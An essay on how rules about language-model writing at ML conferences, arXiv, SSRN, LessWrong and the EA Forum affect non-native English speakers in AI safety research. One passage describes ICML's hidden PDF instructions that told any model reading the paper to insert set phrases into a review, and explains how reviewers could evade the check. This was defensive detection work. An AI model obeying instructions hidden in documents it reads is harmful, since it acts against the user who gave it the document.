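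Names are a crude way to infer someone's first language. A researcher called Chen may have grown up in Toronto, and one called Martin in Lyon. *Bridging Language Barriers* relies on the origins of names, while Lin and colleagues also use the institution's country and require every author of a paper to fit. Their software identifies ethnicity correctly about 85% of the time, but ethnicity is only a proxy for language. Random errors make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference between native and non-native speakers could be larger than reported. Holzwarth and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead use the institution's country, which groups a Brazilian postdoc in Boston with Americans.

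Early adopters also differ from those who wait. *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (Cong and Zhu, 2024) found substantial differences in adoption by native language, career stage, gender and discipline across more than 627,000 arXiv papers. A young researcher who tries every new tool might have increased their output anyway. Kusumegi and colleagues' comparison with similar authors reduces this problem, but it can't match people on ambition or on whether they will soon apply for a job.

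Larger teams can also make a group seem more productive when papers are tallied by author, even if the group produces no more papers in total. One extra paper from a team of five adds five to the tally, while one from a person working alone adds one. In Lin and colleagues' data, the Chinese articles had 5.5 authors on average and the English-named ones 1.7. Differences in team size needn't bias a comparison of the same authors over time, but growth in team size after 2023 would.

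These problems bias the results in different directions and are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In several independent datasets, use is higher where English is weaker, and the gains in output are also larger where English is weaker. The tools have probably helped non-native authors write more papers, and have probably helped them somewhat more than native authors. There is no comparable evidence on acceptance.

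### Evidence from safety research

The direct evidence from AI safety is anecdotal. The native Russian speaker who wrote an EA Forum post about routes into the field used Claude to help translate it, and the LessWrong user who felt watched by thousands of examiners relies on a language model for grammar and phrasing. Both accounts show that such tools help some people take part, but not whether these authors now write more than before or whether their work is better received.

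None of the large studies measures any of this for AI safety research. Three of them cover only biomedicine, and the main study of output leaves out core AI research. Liang and colleagues' figure for computer science is the closest available estimate of how common the tools are, but it is two years old. It also doesn't cover forum posts, which may differ a lot from conference papers because of their length and conversational tone.

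Much of the missing evidence could come from existing records. ICLR publishes reviews of both rejected and accepted submissions, so researchers could compare acceptance rates for safety papers by the country of the authors' institutions before and after 2023. Training programmes for new safety researchers could do the same with their applications, and could ask applicants about their first language instead of guessing it from their names. They would need to count rejected applicants too, since a programme that simply grows will admit more non-native speakers without becoming easier for them to enter.

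The forums are harder to study because many members use pseudonyms and don't say where they live. Researchers could survey members about how long a post takes to write, with and without a language model, and how many replies it gets. They would have to ask native speakers the same questions.

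## Conference and preprint server rules on model-assisted writing

Suppose a researcher in Recife writes a machine learning paper in Portuguese, has a language model translate it into English and checks the result against the original. The arguments and results are the author's own, but the model chose nearly every English word. NeurIPS, ICLR and arXiv all allow this. They differ on whether the author must disclose the model's use and on what happens if the author misses a mistake.

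### From a ban to disclosure

Early rules were stricter. In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, ICML's call for papers prohibited text generated by a language model unless it was part of the paper's experiments. After complaints, the organisers explained that authors could still use such tools to edit or polish their own text. That helped people who drafted in English, but the researcher in Recife would have been in an awkward position, having written the whole paper in Portuguese and hardly any of the English text. ICML has since dropped the ban.

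The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had looser rules for its own 2023 conference, where authors did not have to disclose tools that only helped with their English. But ACL warned that people who could not tell when a tool's output departed from their ideas might do better to write simpler, more accurate English themselves.

The newer rules rely on authors to disclose their use of models and take responsibility for the text. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which covers the 2027 conference, calls for the most detail. Several penalties involve desk rejection, where the organisers reject a paper regardless of its reviewers' opinions.

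| Venue | Translating the paper with a model | What the author must disclose | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | Allowed | Nothing, if the model only helped with writing, editing or formatting | Loss of publication status for unsound content, such as invented references |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Allowed | Nothing for editing help; the rule does not name translation | Sanctions for ethics violations, including loss of publication status |
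| ICLR 2026 | Allowed | Any use, in the paper and on the submission form | Desk rejection for extensive undisclosed use or false content |
| ICLR 2027 | Allowed | "Assist with translation", which may not mean the paper itself | Desk rejection for serious falsehoods, plagiarism or misrepresentation |
| arXiv | Allowed if faithful to the original | Significant use, following the norms of the field | One-year suspension for unchecked model output |

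### What the author in Recife has to disclose

In 2025, NeurIPS did not require authors to declare a model they used "only for writing, editing, or formatting purposes", as long as its use did not affect the methodology, rigour or originality of the research. Translation fits that description well, although NeurIPS did not mention translation by name. Authors could report such use in a separate survey.

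The 2026 NeurIPS wording is narrower. It exempts "spell checkers and grammar suggestions, aid for editing purposes, and basic code assistance", and requires authors to describe any model that is an important, original or non-standard part of their method. Translating a finished paper is more than editing, but it isn't part of the method. The author probably doesn't need to disclose it, since the rule is meant to document how researchers got their results.

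An author can disclose machine translation in one sentence even when it isn't required, but should word it carefully. NeurIPS reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, so submissions may not contain identifying information. "We wrote this paper in Portuguese" names nobody, but in a small subfield it could narrow the possibilities to a few research groups. "We used a language model to translate this paper into English" avoids this by leaving out the original language.

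ICLR's simpler rule for 2026 required authors to disclose any use of a language model, from improving grammar to drafting whole sections. The researcher in Recife therefore had to disclose the translation, and a colleague who had a model correct a few uses of "a" and "the" had to disclose that too.

During the review period, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed use of language models. Translating a whole paper with a model would probably count as extensive use. However, the organisers used AI-text detectors only to select papers for closer inspection, and promised to act only if an area chair or senior area chair overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references. Someone who translated carefully but forgot to disclose it was therefore probably at less risk than under a strict reading of the rule.

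ICLR desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 valid submissions (4%), according to its March 2026 retrospective. That total covers all procedural and content violations, and ICLR does not report how many involved language models. It attributes part of the unusually high rate to its search for invented references.

The software looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and on the web, and it sometimes flagged real references because authors had translated a non-English title into English. If the researcher in Recife cites a Brazilian thesis under an English title, a search may find nothing. At least three people checked each flagged submission before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. Giving the original title, with the English in brackets, should make a false alarm less likely.

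For 2027, ICLR requires every paper to include a disclosure section, which doesn't count towards the page limit. Authors must disclose some common uses of a model, including "assist with translation". ICLR only recommends disclosing others, including editing for readability and drafting parts of the paper.

It is unclear what ICLR means by translation. The list puts it between implementing methods and cleaning datasets, so ICLR may mean translating research material. If a model translates interview answers or test questions, a mistake could change the results, which is a good reason to require disclosure. If ICLR means translating the paper itself, the rule oddly requires disclosure from the researcher in Recife, who wrote every sentence in Portuguese, but not from a native speaker who had a model draft the introduction.

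The author should disclose the translation under either reading. ICLR's sample statement also covers how authors checked the model's work, so a suitable entry might be: "We used a language model to translate the manuscript into English. One author compared every sentence with the original." Authors may worry that reviewers will think less of a translated paper. The mandatory section should help, because every submission will have one and many will list several uses.

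### Responsibility for translation errors

All these rules make authors responsible for the whole text, even if they disclose which tool produced it. For example, the Portuguese "o modelo pretende cooperar" means "the model intends to cooperate". If a tool translates it as "the model pretends to cooperate", the paper wrongly describes the model as deceptive, and the author is responsible for the error. A current language model is unlikely to mistranslate such a well-known false friend, but it could make a subtler mistake of the same kind.

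At ICLR, a substantial falsehood produced by a model violates the code of ethics and may lead to desk rejection. One mistranslated verb would probably not count as substantial unless the paper's conclusion depended on it. Organisers are much more likely to notice an invented reference than a mistranslation, because they can check a reference without understanding the argument.

NeurIPS also warns authors that invented references violate its code of conduct. It can punish violations of its code of ethics, which do not include using a translation tool, by removing people from the reviewing system, revoking a paper's publication, informing the authors' institutions and sharing their identities with other conferences.

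### Stricter rules for reviewers

Conferences restrict reviewers' use of language models more than authors' use, because a reviewer who pastes a submission into a chatbot may be giving unpublished work to an outside company. People who submit papers often have to review other people's papers, so the stricter rules affect many authors too.

In 2025, NeurIPS prohibited reviewers from sharing submissions with any language model. They could still ask a model about general concepts and have it check the grammar and phrasing of their own reviews, if they took care not to leak anything confidential. This let non-native English speakers write a review in rough English and have a model correct it.

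For 2026, NeurIPS planned an experiment in which every reviewer would be allowed to use a language model on some papers but not on others. Where models were allowed, reviewers could use only the one provided through OpenReview, the website that handles submissions and reviews. On the other papers, reviewers who are not native English speakers could not use a model to check their grammar, which the previous year's rules had allowed.

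ICLR's 2026 rule was more lenient toward people who struggle with written English. It acknowledged that models can improve the grammar and clarity of a review, and let reviewers use them for this if they disclosed it. A reviewer who breached a paper's confidentiality could have all of their own submissions desk rejected.

ICLR also ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely generated. Area chairs considered this when judging a review's quality. ICLR did not want to penalise reviewers who used a model for the writing but made sound judgements. This seems the right approach for non-native speakers, although it relies on busy area chairs to work out whether the judgements in a generated review are sound.

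### The ICML rejections

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes the two policies ICML applied to its 2026 reviewers. Policy A prohibited any use of language models, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand the paper and related work, and to polish reviews. Reviewers stated a preference first, and ICML placed nobody who strongly preferred Policy B under Policy A.

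ICML then checked whether the Policy A reviewers kept to the rule. Before sending out the papers, it hid text in each PDF instructing language models to include two particular phrases in any review they wrote. ICML picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the PDF to a model and copied its output. People also inspected every flagged review, for example to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text.

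The check found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted those reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewer designated for each paper had broken the rule. Some of the papers already had a full set of reviews. ICML also removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because the check had flagged more than half of their reviews.

Agarwal and colleagues make no judgement about the reviewers' intentions or the quality of their reviews, so nobody knows how many wanted help with English. The method probably caught few people who used a model only for that help. A reviewer who wrote in Portuguese and pasted only the finished review into a translator would have broken Policy A, but the hidden instruction in the PDF would not have reached the translator. Someone who uploaded the PDF to read it in Portuguese, then asked for help with the review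 in the same chat, could well have been caught.

The check is also easy to evade. Agarwal and colleagues note that the method was publicly known for almost all of the review period, and a reviewer could remove the instruction or edit out the phrases. In tests, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time. The true number of violations is therefore probably higher than 795.

### What a ban costs someone who writes English slowly

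There are no good measurements of how much longer reviewing takes in a second language, but the extra time can be roughly estimated. ICLR's 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews in 2026, or about four each. Suppose a native speaker needs four hours per paper, or 16 hours in total, and a non-native speaker needs 50% more, or 24 hours. The 50% figure is roughly what ecologists from countries with moderate English proficiency reported for reading and writing papers, so it may not apply to reviews. If a language model could save half of the additional eight hours, a ban would add four hours to this reviewer's work per conference.

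Finishing reviews late can do a reviewer more harm than the extra hours spent writing them. At NeurIPS 2026, authors who also review can't see the reviews of their own papers until they have finished all their assigned reviews, and neither can their co-authors. The restriction can last until two days before the author response period ends. A slow writer could therefore have only two days to draft a response, which also has to be in English.

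Reviewers who write less to save time may also have their reviews flagged. ICLR gives excessively short reviews as an example of what conferences flag as possibly low in quality. Three precise sentences can be more useful than a page of generated comments, but someone overseeing dozens of papers may not recognize this.

ICML avoided most of this problem by offering a choice of policies, because anyone who needed help could ask for Policy B. Reviewers who said they would accept either policy took a risk if they had not considered how much they relied on a model for English. They may also have been unsure whether the ban covered translation services and grammar checkers built on language models.

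The 2025 NeurIPS rule seems a better compromise for conferences that want a single policy. It prohibited reviewers from giving papers to language models but let them use models to polish their own writing. A review can still reveal a paper's main idea, so this rule protects confidentiality less well than a complete ban on language help, but a complete ban is very hard to enforce. ICML's hidden instruction detects models that read the PDF, which the 2025 rule prohibited.

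### arXiv now requires a full English version

Until February 2026, a researcher could post a paper in Portuguese on arXiv with only an English abstract. Since 11 February, arXiv has also required the full paper in English. It accepts automated translations "as long as their content is faithful to the original paper", according to the announcement quoted by Slator, a news outlet for the translation industry. The researcher can still include the Portuguese text, but it must come after the English.

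arXiv has also asked authors since 2023 to report significant use of text-generating AI, following the norms of their field. A model that translated the whole paper probably qualifies.

An author who uploads PDFs has to combine both language versions in one file, according to arXiv's help page *Submissions in Languages Other Than English and Multiple-Language Submissions*. In late March 2026 that page still described the old rule, under which an English abstract was enough, so it is not a safe guide to what arXiv accepts. If a Brazilian journal has already published the paper and holds the copyright, the author needs its permission to post a translation, according to another help page, *Translations*. A newcomer may also need an endorsement from an established arXiv author.

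Researchers in France who send papers to arXiv through the national repository HAL must still follow the rule. Magron writes that HAL now checks for an English translation before it passes a paper on.

arXiv's main reason is moderation. About 300 volunteers check that submissions are plausible scientific papers, and they can't judge a paper they can't read. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Physics Today that he used to spend about 30 seconds on each paper when he moderated astrophysics. He also argues that English versions reach more readers. arXiv had discussed the change for years, and Wijers names two triggers, the growth in submissions and the arrival of free, adequate translation software.

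### The objections from French mathematicians

The announcement drew more than 45 critical comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators call a record. Many came from French mathematicians, whose field has a long tradition of publishing in French. Physics Today mentions a 2005 French paper on algebraic geometry with more than 1,200 citations. One commenter wrote that people will read important articles in any language. Others objected that the policy treats languages other than English as second-class and makes it harder to take part in science. Several said they might stop using arXiv.

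Critics also worry about accuracy, because the rule can put a machine translation of uncertain quality ahead of an original that a mathematician worded precisely. Wijers, of arXiv, considers AI translation "good but not good enough" and advises authors to verify it, according to a Slashdot summary of a Nature report. The summary also describes a 2025 study of translation between Chinese and English in which GPT-5 scored nearly 77, human experts 80 and most other models under 60. Newer models have probably improved on that.

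These two positions are compatible if authors can correct what the software gets wrong. Wijers thinks leading scientists everywhere must have decent passive knowledge of English, so they should be able to check a translation they could not have written. That is probably true of most established mathematicians, but less true of a first-year student, who may need the translation because their English is weak.

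Some critics suggested that moderators could translate papers themselves, and others volunteered to moderate in their own languages. Licia Verde, who chairs arXiv's science advisory council, replied that authors should keep control over how their work is presented. This is a good argument against arXiv publishing its own translation of someone's paper, but a weaker one against a moderator using a translation privately. A moderator deciding in 30 seconds whether a text is a real scientific paper can use a much less accurate translation than arXiv would need to publish under the author's name.

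Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, expects the rule to bring in more papers from authors who write in other languages, because moderators will be able to assess them. Wijers does not expect the rule to be permanent. arXiv plans to revisit it in a couple of years, and Wijers thinks the site may be able to translate papers on demand in about five years.

In *A global AI community requires language-diverse publishing*, Lepp and Sarin (2024) had already argued that requiring publication in English reinforces wider patterns of extraction in AI. They don't see language models as a remedy. They want conferences to offer publication and presentation in several languages, and reviewers to stop judging whether a paper's language is appropriate. The arXiv rule moves in the opposite direction, although authors can still post a bilingual paper.

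The rule probably has little effect on alignment research, because researchers in the field already write almost everything in English. It mostly affects someone who would have posted a paper in Portuguese for a local audience. That person now has to produce and check an English version first, and may decide to post the paper elsewhere.

SSRN, which is stricter than arXiv, matters less to technical alignment work but more to researchers who write about AI law or economics. Since 1 December 2025 it has not accepted non-English submissions, even those with an English title and abstract. The help page *Does SSRN accept non-English submissions?* attributes the rule to a sustained rise in submissions and to research integrity problems, and adds that SSRN offers no translation service. The researcher in Recife would have to submit the English translation as the paper. Unlike arXiv, SSRN does not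 present its rule as a way to attract more authors who write in other languages.

### Limits on reviews and position papers

Another arXiv rule, on review articles and position papers, may affect alignment researchers more. Review articles survey earlier work, and position papers argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or experiment. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science category accepts either kind only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. Authors have to submit proof of this, and arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

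arXiv blames a flood of submissions. Language models have made papers "fast and easy to write", especially ones without new research results, according to the statement quoted by 404 Media. Officially the rule isn't new. The Decoder explains that arXiv never formally accepted these types of paper, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

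Suppose a researcher in Recife has written a philosophical argument about whether a model could hide its goals during training. Because the paper has no experiment, an arXiv moderator may well class it as a position paper. However good the translation, the author would then need a conference or journal to accept the paper before arXiv would post it. Peer review can take months and involves answering reviewers in English. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, with its own rules on generated text.

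The rule applies equally to native speakers, but it removes an easy way to publish a conceptual argument, and the alternative requires more English. Authors who want quick feedback on such an argument now have a stronger reason to post it on a forum.

### A one-year ban for unchecked output

arXiv's harshest penalty is for authors who post model output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced in 2026 that the penalty was a one-year ban. It applies if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check what a model had generated, according to 404 Media. His examples are invented references and comments that the model left in the text, such as an offer to make changes or a reminder to fill in the real numbers.

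Sigurðsson gave a similar account to CERN Courier (2026), which describes the ban as enforcement of existing rules. arXiv's *Code of Conduct* already allowed a warning or suspension for violations, although the December 2025 version did not mention AI or a one-year term. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In some cases, arXiv will then accept only peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

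Anna Abalkina, who studies fraudulent publishing, welcomed the ban because it is aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers. She told Times Higher Education that legitimate authors can still appeal. She said of the ban's decisiveness, "We have a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms." Times Higher Education also cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in preprints, a scale that helps explain the ban's severity.

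Authors who translate a paper with a chatbot can break the rule by accident, even though the ban is not aimed at translated papers. An author may have to translate a long paper in ten or more pieces, and the chatbot may begin each reply with "Here is the translation" or end it with an offer to adjust the tone. If the author copies one of these lines into the paper, it becomes the kind of evidence that Dietterich describes. A moderator cannot tell whether the author carefully checked every other sentence.

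A model that translates the bibliography may also translate the title of a Portuguese article into English, or change it slightly, and the citation can then seem to refer to a paper that doesn't exist. The author should leave the reference list out of the translation, then search the final English text for stray comments from the model. Co-authors should also check the paper before they agree to the submission, because arXiv typically holds all of them responsible.

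## Rules on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum

Much conceptual alignment work appears on a forum first, so the author in Recife could post the essay on hidden goals there instead of waiting for peer review. But on LessWrong, moderators assess each new user's first post or comment and may reject it with feedback. Moderators at the EA Forum (2026) do the same. They let most first posts onto the front page, move a minority to the author's personal blog, where posts are less visible, and ban obvious spammers.

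A moderator explained in a 2025 LessWrong thread that moderators try to spend a few minutes on each new user, so it helps to be able to rely on style. A post translated by a language model tends to have that model's style, so a moderator may reject it before getting to the argument.

### From a minute per 50 words to marked blocks

LessWrong adopted its first policy on LLM writing on 24 March 2025, according to *llm acceptable use policy*. Established users could get help from a model if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. LessWrong suggested spending at least one minute of work per 50 words. Authors could not include anything they had not verified or did not understand, and had to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. A note on the policy bars first-time writers from using any AI text.

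The rule about style mattered most. When LessWrong updated the policy in March 2026, its moderators admitted that this rule had effectively banned LLM writing. They had enforced it mostly consistently on new users but very inconsistently on existing ones.

The 2026 policy instead defines "LLM output" as text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, or text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. Light editing by a model doesn't count, and neither does an author's own write-up of facts or arguments that a model helped to find. Authors have to put LLM output in a marked block that shows which model was involved. The site runs an automated detector on posts and rejects any that score above a threshold. This now applies to established users too, and the moderators said they would lower the threshold.

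The policy defines "substantially" only in a footnote, which reads "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, a moderator explained that a model may suggest changes to a few individual sentences, but may not rewrite several in a row or add paragraphs. This limit is awkward for people whose English is weak, because their drafts need far more corrections than a native speaker's. In the invented draft about reading a model's reasoning, correcting only the grammar changed four sentences out of five, though only by a few words each. A moderator who counts the edited sentences could mistake this for heavy editing.

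The moderators tried to make the blocks unobtrusive, and they insist that a post may contain plenty of LLM text. But one reader mostly skips such sections, and another joked that the blocks would show whom to ignore. The moderators also warn that a new user's post is unlikely to be approved if it consists largely of LLM blocks. A newcomer's fully translated essay may therefore be rejected by the detector if it is outside a block, and will probably be rejected by a moderator if it is inside one.

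The 2026 policy does not mention the Alignment Forum, which does not seem to have published separate rules. Newcomers can reach it only by promotion from LessWrong, so their work goes through LessWrong's checks first. It is unclear whether the detector also scans what established members post directly on the Alignment Forum.

### The argument from testimony

The moderators' view of posts as testimony draws heavily on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a LessWrong post by the user TsviBT. The argument runs as follows:

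1. Readers care mainly about the thinking that produced the words.
2. As of 2025, LLM text has no such thinking behind it.
3. LLM text therefore can't do what human text does in communication.
4. People therefore should not share LLM text as if someone had written it, and it is unwise to read it as though someone had.

In support of the first premise, TsviBT imagines two people who think differently but publish identical texts. Readers should still treat the texts differently, because they want to ask the author questions, see the author's views develop and track how reliable the author is on each subject. They also want to know where a claim comes from. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice of dishonesty, it matters whether both are just repeating what Eve told them. Similarly, Yudkowsky's "I expect" is useful because readers can ask him why he expects it and judge him on his earlier forecasts.

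The premise holds for some texts more than others. One commenter compares a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics, with a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses. If a model had produced both, the number would be just as valuable, because anyone can check it, but the accounts would be worthless. Alignment posts fall between these extremes, because readers can check a proof but not whether the author really finds an argument convincing.

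Commenters objected more to the second premise. One pointed out that current models correct their own work and look up new information during a task. TsviBT replied that models still lack the deeper processes that generate new concepts. LessWrong's moderators avoid this dispute by pointing out that the norm holds as long as the person posting the text did not produce it. TsviBT likewise says that even if models have minds, their text is not the testimony of the person who posts it.

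This weaker premise is easier to defend, but it applies to human ghostwriters too. One commenter on the testimony post accepts that and thinks ghostwriting was never a problem before because it cost so much more. By contrast, a commenter on the EA Forum sees no reason to single out AI, because busy senior researchers already talk ideas through with junior colleagues who then write the articles.

### A translated essay as testimony

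A model's translation of the essay from Recife keeps most of what TsviBT wants from a text. The author worked out the argument, believes it and can answer questions about it. TsviBT also values writing because it leads to new thoughts, and the author had those while writing in Portuguese. TsviBT asks people who post LLM text to share the prompt instead. Here the prompt contains a complete essay, which the author could publish alongside the translation.

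A good translation keeps the order of the argument and much of the emphasis, but it replaces the author's wording with the model's. TsviBT considers word choice, emphasis and sentence structure valuable because they reveal how a person thinks. The Portuguese "pode" is as ambiguous as the Spanish "puede", and if the model picks the wrong meaning, the post will state a belief that the author doesn't hold. The moderators worry that a reader will ask why the author is so confident, and the author will have to admit that the sentence came from the model.

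The argument is therefore a good reason to check a translation closely, but it gives little reason to treat a checked translation as nobody's testimony. Human translators also choose every word, and readers still treat a translated book as its author's testimony. The argument is much stronger against authors who can't read English well enough to check the translation, because they can't honestly vouch for it.

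TsviBT would rather read the clumsy version of a true and interesting idea from someone who struggles to express it, even if the text is literally incorrect. This is encouraging for people who can write rough English, but it doesn't help those who can't write English at all.

LessWrong's definition of LLM output doesn't mention translation. The closest item is text that a person wrote and a model then substantially revised. Since a translation replaces every word, it probably belongs in a block. A moderator called transcription of dictation "a completely different use-case" that needs no block if the later editing is light. Translation is also meant to preserve what someone has already said, but unlike transcription, it can't keep the original words. One commenter, who would be happy to see LLM-assisted writing banned, might still make exceptions for straightforward transcription and machine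 translation.

LessWrong's moderators gave their clearest replies on language in the thread under the 2025 policy. When someone asked about exceptions for mental disabilities, a moderator answered that there are no exceptions and mentioned "second language use" as another common request. The moderator explained that a good reason for using a model doesn't make the output better, and that checking people's reasons would take too much time.

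A longer reply to a non-native speaker makes the same practical point. It says the situation is sad but there is no workable alternative, and argues that a ban at worst returns everyone to where they were before LLMs. That isn't quite true, because before ChatGPT nobody would have suspected a non-native speaker of cheating because their English was too smooth.

### Writing as proof of effort

Other LessWrong users care more about effort. A commenter on the LessWrong policy describes writing as a "proof-of-work", a computing term for a calculation that takes a lot of computation and so shows that a request is serious. Someone who spends a week on an essay presumably thinks it is worth reading. If a model can write one in a minute, length and polish no longer show that the person posting it thinks so.

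*llm acceptable use policy* turns the idea into a rule that writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. If an author generates a post in one minute and 300 people each spend ten minutes on it before they realise it has no substance, they lose 50 hours in total. Moderators are the first to lose time, and in the 2025 thread on LessWrong, one of them counted four or five LLM-written submissions a day and judged them clearly worse than the rest.

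A carefully translated essay easily meets this standard. The author may have spent weeks on the Portuguese original and another evening checking the English. But readers see only the fluent English, which looks like a minute's work.

Requiring authors to prove their effort in English is also unfair. If the same post takes a native speaker 10 hours and a non-native speaker 15, readers gain nothing from the extra five. Publishing the original-language text would show the effort better. A commenter on the EA Forum suggests sharing the whole conversation with the model, which they think could be especially helpful when non-native speakers have used it to translate their thoughts.

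### Posts that the author stands behind

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected to the 2026 policy in the comments on LessWrong. He often dictates a rough draft and gives the recording to Google's Gemini, along with samples of his past writing and instructions to preserve his voice, then edits the result. By his reading of the rules, he would have had to mark several of his popular posts as LLM output, a label he associates with text to ignore. He would instead have broken the rule or published the posts on a personal blog.

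Nanda suggested a tag that shows how much a model contributed. A moderator answered that this would defeat the purpose, because readers of a post written partly by AI can't tell whether a phrase like "I was surprised" describes a real experience. Nanda then proposed letting authors declare that they stand by the content as much as if they had written it themselves. The moderators don't trust people to judge this correctly. They have seen experienced users get it wrong too, though less often than new ones.

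The four posts of his own that Nanda linked, however, all scored 0.0 on the detector, and the moderators thought they read well. One told him the result is acceptable if he isn't worried that he'll have to disown a claim when someone asks about it. Another agreed that a rule allowing text "written or dictated by a human" seemed reasonable. This moderator was also willing to let people with other heavily edited posts ask, before publishing, for permission to leave out the block.

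In practice, an assisted post is safe if it sounds like a person and the author can defend it. Nanda has an advantage unrelated to the quality of his ideas, because he has years of published English for Gemini to imitate and can tell when a phrase isn't his. A newcomer translating a first essay has no English samples to provide and will find it harder to notice when the result sounds like a model wrote it.

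The rule also depends more on wording than on where the ideas came from. A native speaker may take every argument from a model and retell it in their own words without a block, while the author in Recife, who thought of every argument, probably needs one. One commenter thought it much more important to know when a model helped with the research. Another pointed to a post on solar storms, researched with LLM help, that the moderators had selected for promotion. An expert later judged its plasma physics mostly wrong. A moderator tentatively agreed that the post had more errors than it should have, but still thought most complaints about its use of LLMs missed the point.

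### A removed comment

In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, the LessWrong user who felt watched by thousands of examiners complains that moderators removed their comment as LLM-generated. The comment replied to a short post about why people idealise foreign cultures, and drew on psychology and the user's own experience. The user says they wrote it themselves and asked a model to check the grammar and phrasing.

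Another non-native speaker thought the comment sounded normal and quite smart, and suggested ignoring the removal unless it happened repeatedly. A third user was unsure whether the rules were justified but considered them unfair, because people reflexively read broken English as a sign of weaker thinking. However, the professional editor in the thread found LLM prose more off-putting than slightly broken English, so the comment's author may have had less to gain from the polishing than they thought.

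The author now drafts a text, has a model check it, and then removes anything that sounds too smooth, sometimes putting their own non-native quirks back in. This takes extra time and makes the English worse. The author treats it as language practice for a planned PhD abroad, but worries about other non-native speakers whose ideas never reach readers.

The comment might be allowed today, because a grammar check that changes a few sentences should count as light editing under the 2026 definition. But LessWrong did not relax its standards for new users' submissions, and the older ban on any AI text from first-time writers may still apply.

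Some non-native speakers don't want an exception. When the same complaint appeared under the 2025 policy on LessWrong, another non-native speaker asked why its author couldn't risk some grammar errors or ask a person to read the draft. This user felt much less wary of using AI in their native language than in English, and asked the author to stop speaking for all non-native speakers. Risking errors or asking someone to read the draft is sensible for people with good English and willing friends, but many newcomers have neither.

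### The EA Forum moves from disclosure to labels

The EA Forum published its first policy on LLM writing after LessWrong's 2026 update, and it was softer than LessWrong's. Its moderators decided against a ban because some authors find LLMs very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also didn't want to rely on votes alone, since a post can look good and waste a lot of readers' time before they notice it has only a few bullet points' worth of ideas. Instead, they asked authors to disclose LLM writing at the top of the post. The moderator who wrote the policy confirmed in the comments that this was partly meant to slightly discourage using AI for the final draft.

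The system didn't work well. Some people disclosed uses that didn't require disclosure, such as research or copy-editing, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have edited it substantially. Since 3 July 2026, the EA Forum has instead run every new post through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Depending on the score, a post gets no label or one of three: "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". Comments and short posts called quick takes get no label, though the moderators appreciate it when people disclose AI use there.

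The moderators call Pangram remarkably accurate, based on their own experience under the first policy, but they give no error rates. They use broad bands so that the labels don't depend on exact scores, and they set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI writing will get no label. Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft and waiting a few seconds. If they disagree with it, they can email the moderators or report their own post.

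The policy includes explicit advice for non-native speakers, which the EA Forum had already published in the first version. It recommends that writers either ask a model to point out grammatical problems and make the corrections themselves, or let the model redraft the post and say so in a note at the top. These are strong recommendations, not rules, and the second version no longer requires any disclosure. The note is still a good idea because readers can't tell from a label like "Mostly AI-written" whether the author wrote a full draft first or typed one line into a chatbot. The native Russian speaker's post on routes into AI safety has a note of this kind.

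The moderators demote posts for low quality, not for carrying a label, although they find that LLM-generated posts are more likely to be low quality. The bigger drawback of a label is losing readers. One regular commenter on the EA Forum would probably not read a post if a model wrote half of the words, and the moderators are considering a filter that would let users hide AI-assisted posts. For a newcomer who needs comments more than publication, losing readers could matter as much as a rejection.

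Commenters show little enthusiasm for translated or redrafted posts. One thinks it a shame that readers mistake a non-native speaker's translation for spam, but still advises against LLM-written text because a personal style has become more valuable. Another would rather read grammar errors and odd word choices than an author's ideas mixed with similar ones from a model. An author who had used AI for the wording objected that the ideas were their own and that writing without help would not have made the post better, but admitted that the model sometimes misses points. Someone replied that most AI text on the forum had so far been poor. That may be true, but it doesn't show how good translations of finished essays usually are.

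### Correcting, redrafting and translating under both policies

The same draft can meet quite different treatment depending on the forum and on what the author asks the model to do.

| Use of the model | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Lists errors, which the author fixes | Allowed without a block | Recommended |
| Corrects the draft directly | Allowed without a block if the edits are light | Allowed, with a label if the detector score is high enough |
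| Redrafts an English text | Requires a block | Allowed, probably with a label; a note is recommended |
| Translates a text from another language | Not mentioned, but probably requires a block | Not mentioned; the detector score decides the label |

Correcting errors is the safest use of a model on both forums, but if the model changes more than the author asked, the text may need a block on LessWrong without the author realizing it. The author can avoid this by fixing the errors by hand. The redraft of the invented paragraph would need a block there because it rewrites and reorders every sentence.

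An author who has translated an essay for LessWrong should write to the moderators before posting, attach the original and explain how they checked the English. The moderators have offered this option for heavily edited posts, not specifically for translations, and they may be less generous with someone they don't know. Retyping the translation doesn't help, because whole phrases borrowed from a model still count as LLM output. Single terms don't count, so the author can ask a model for the English word for "recompensa" and write the sentence themselves.

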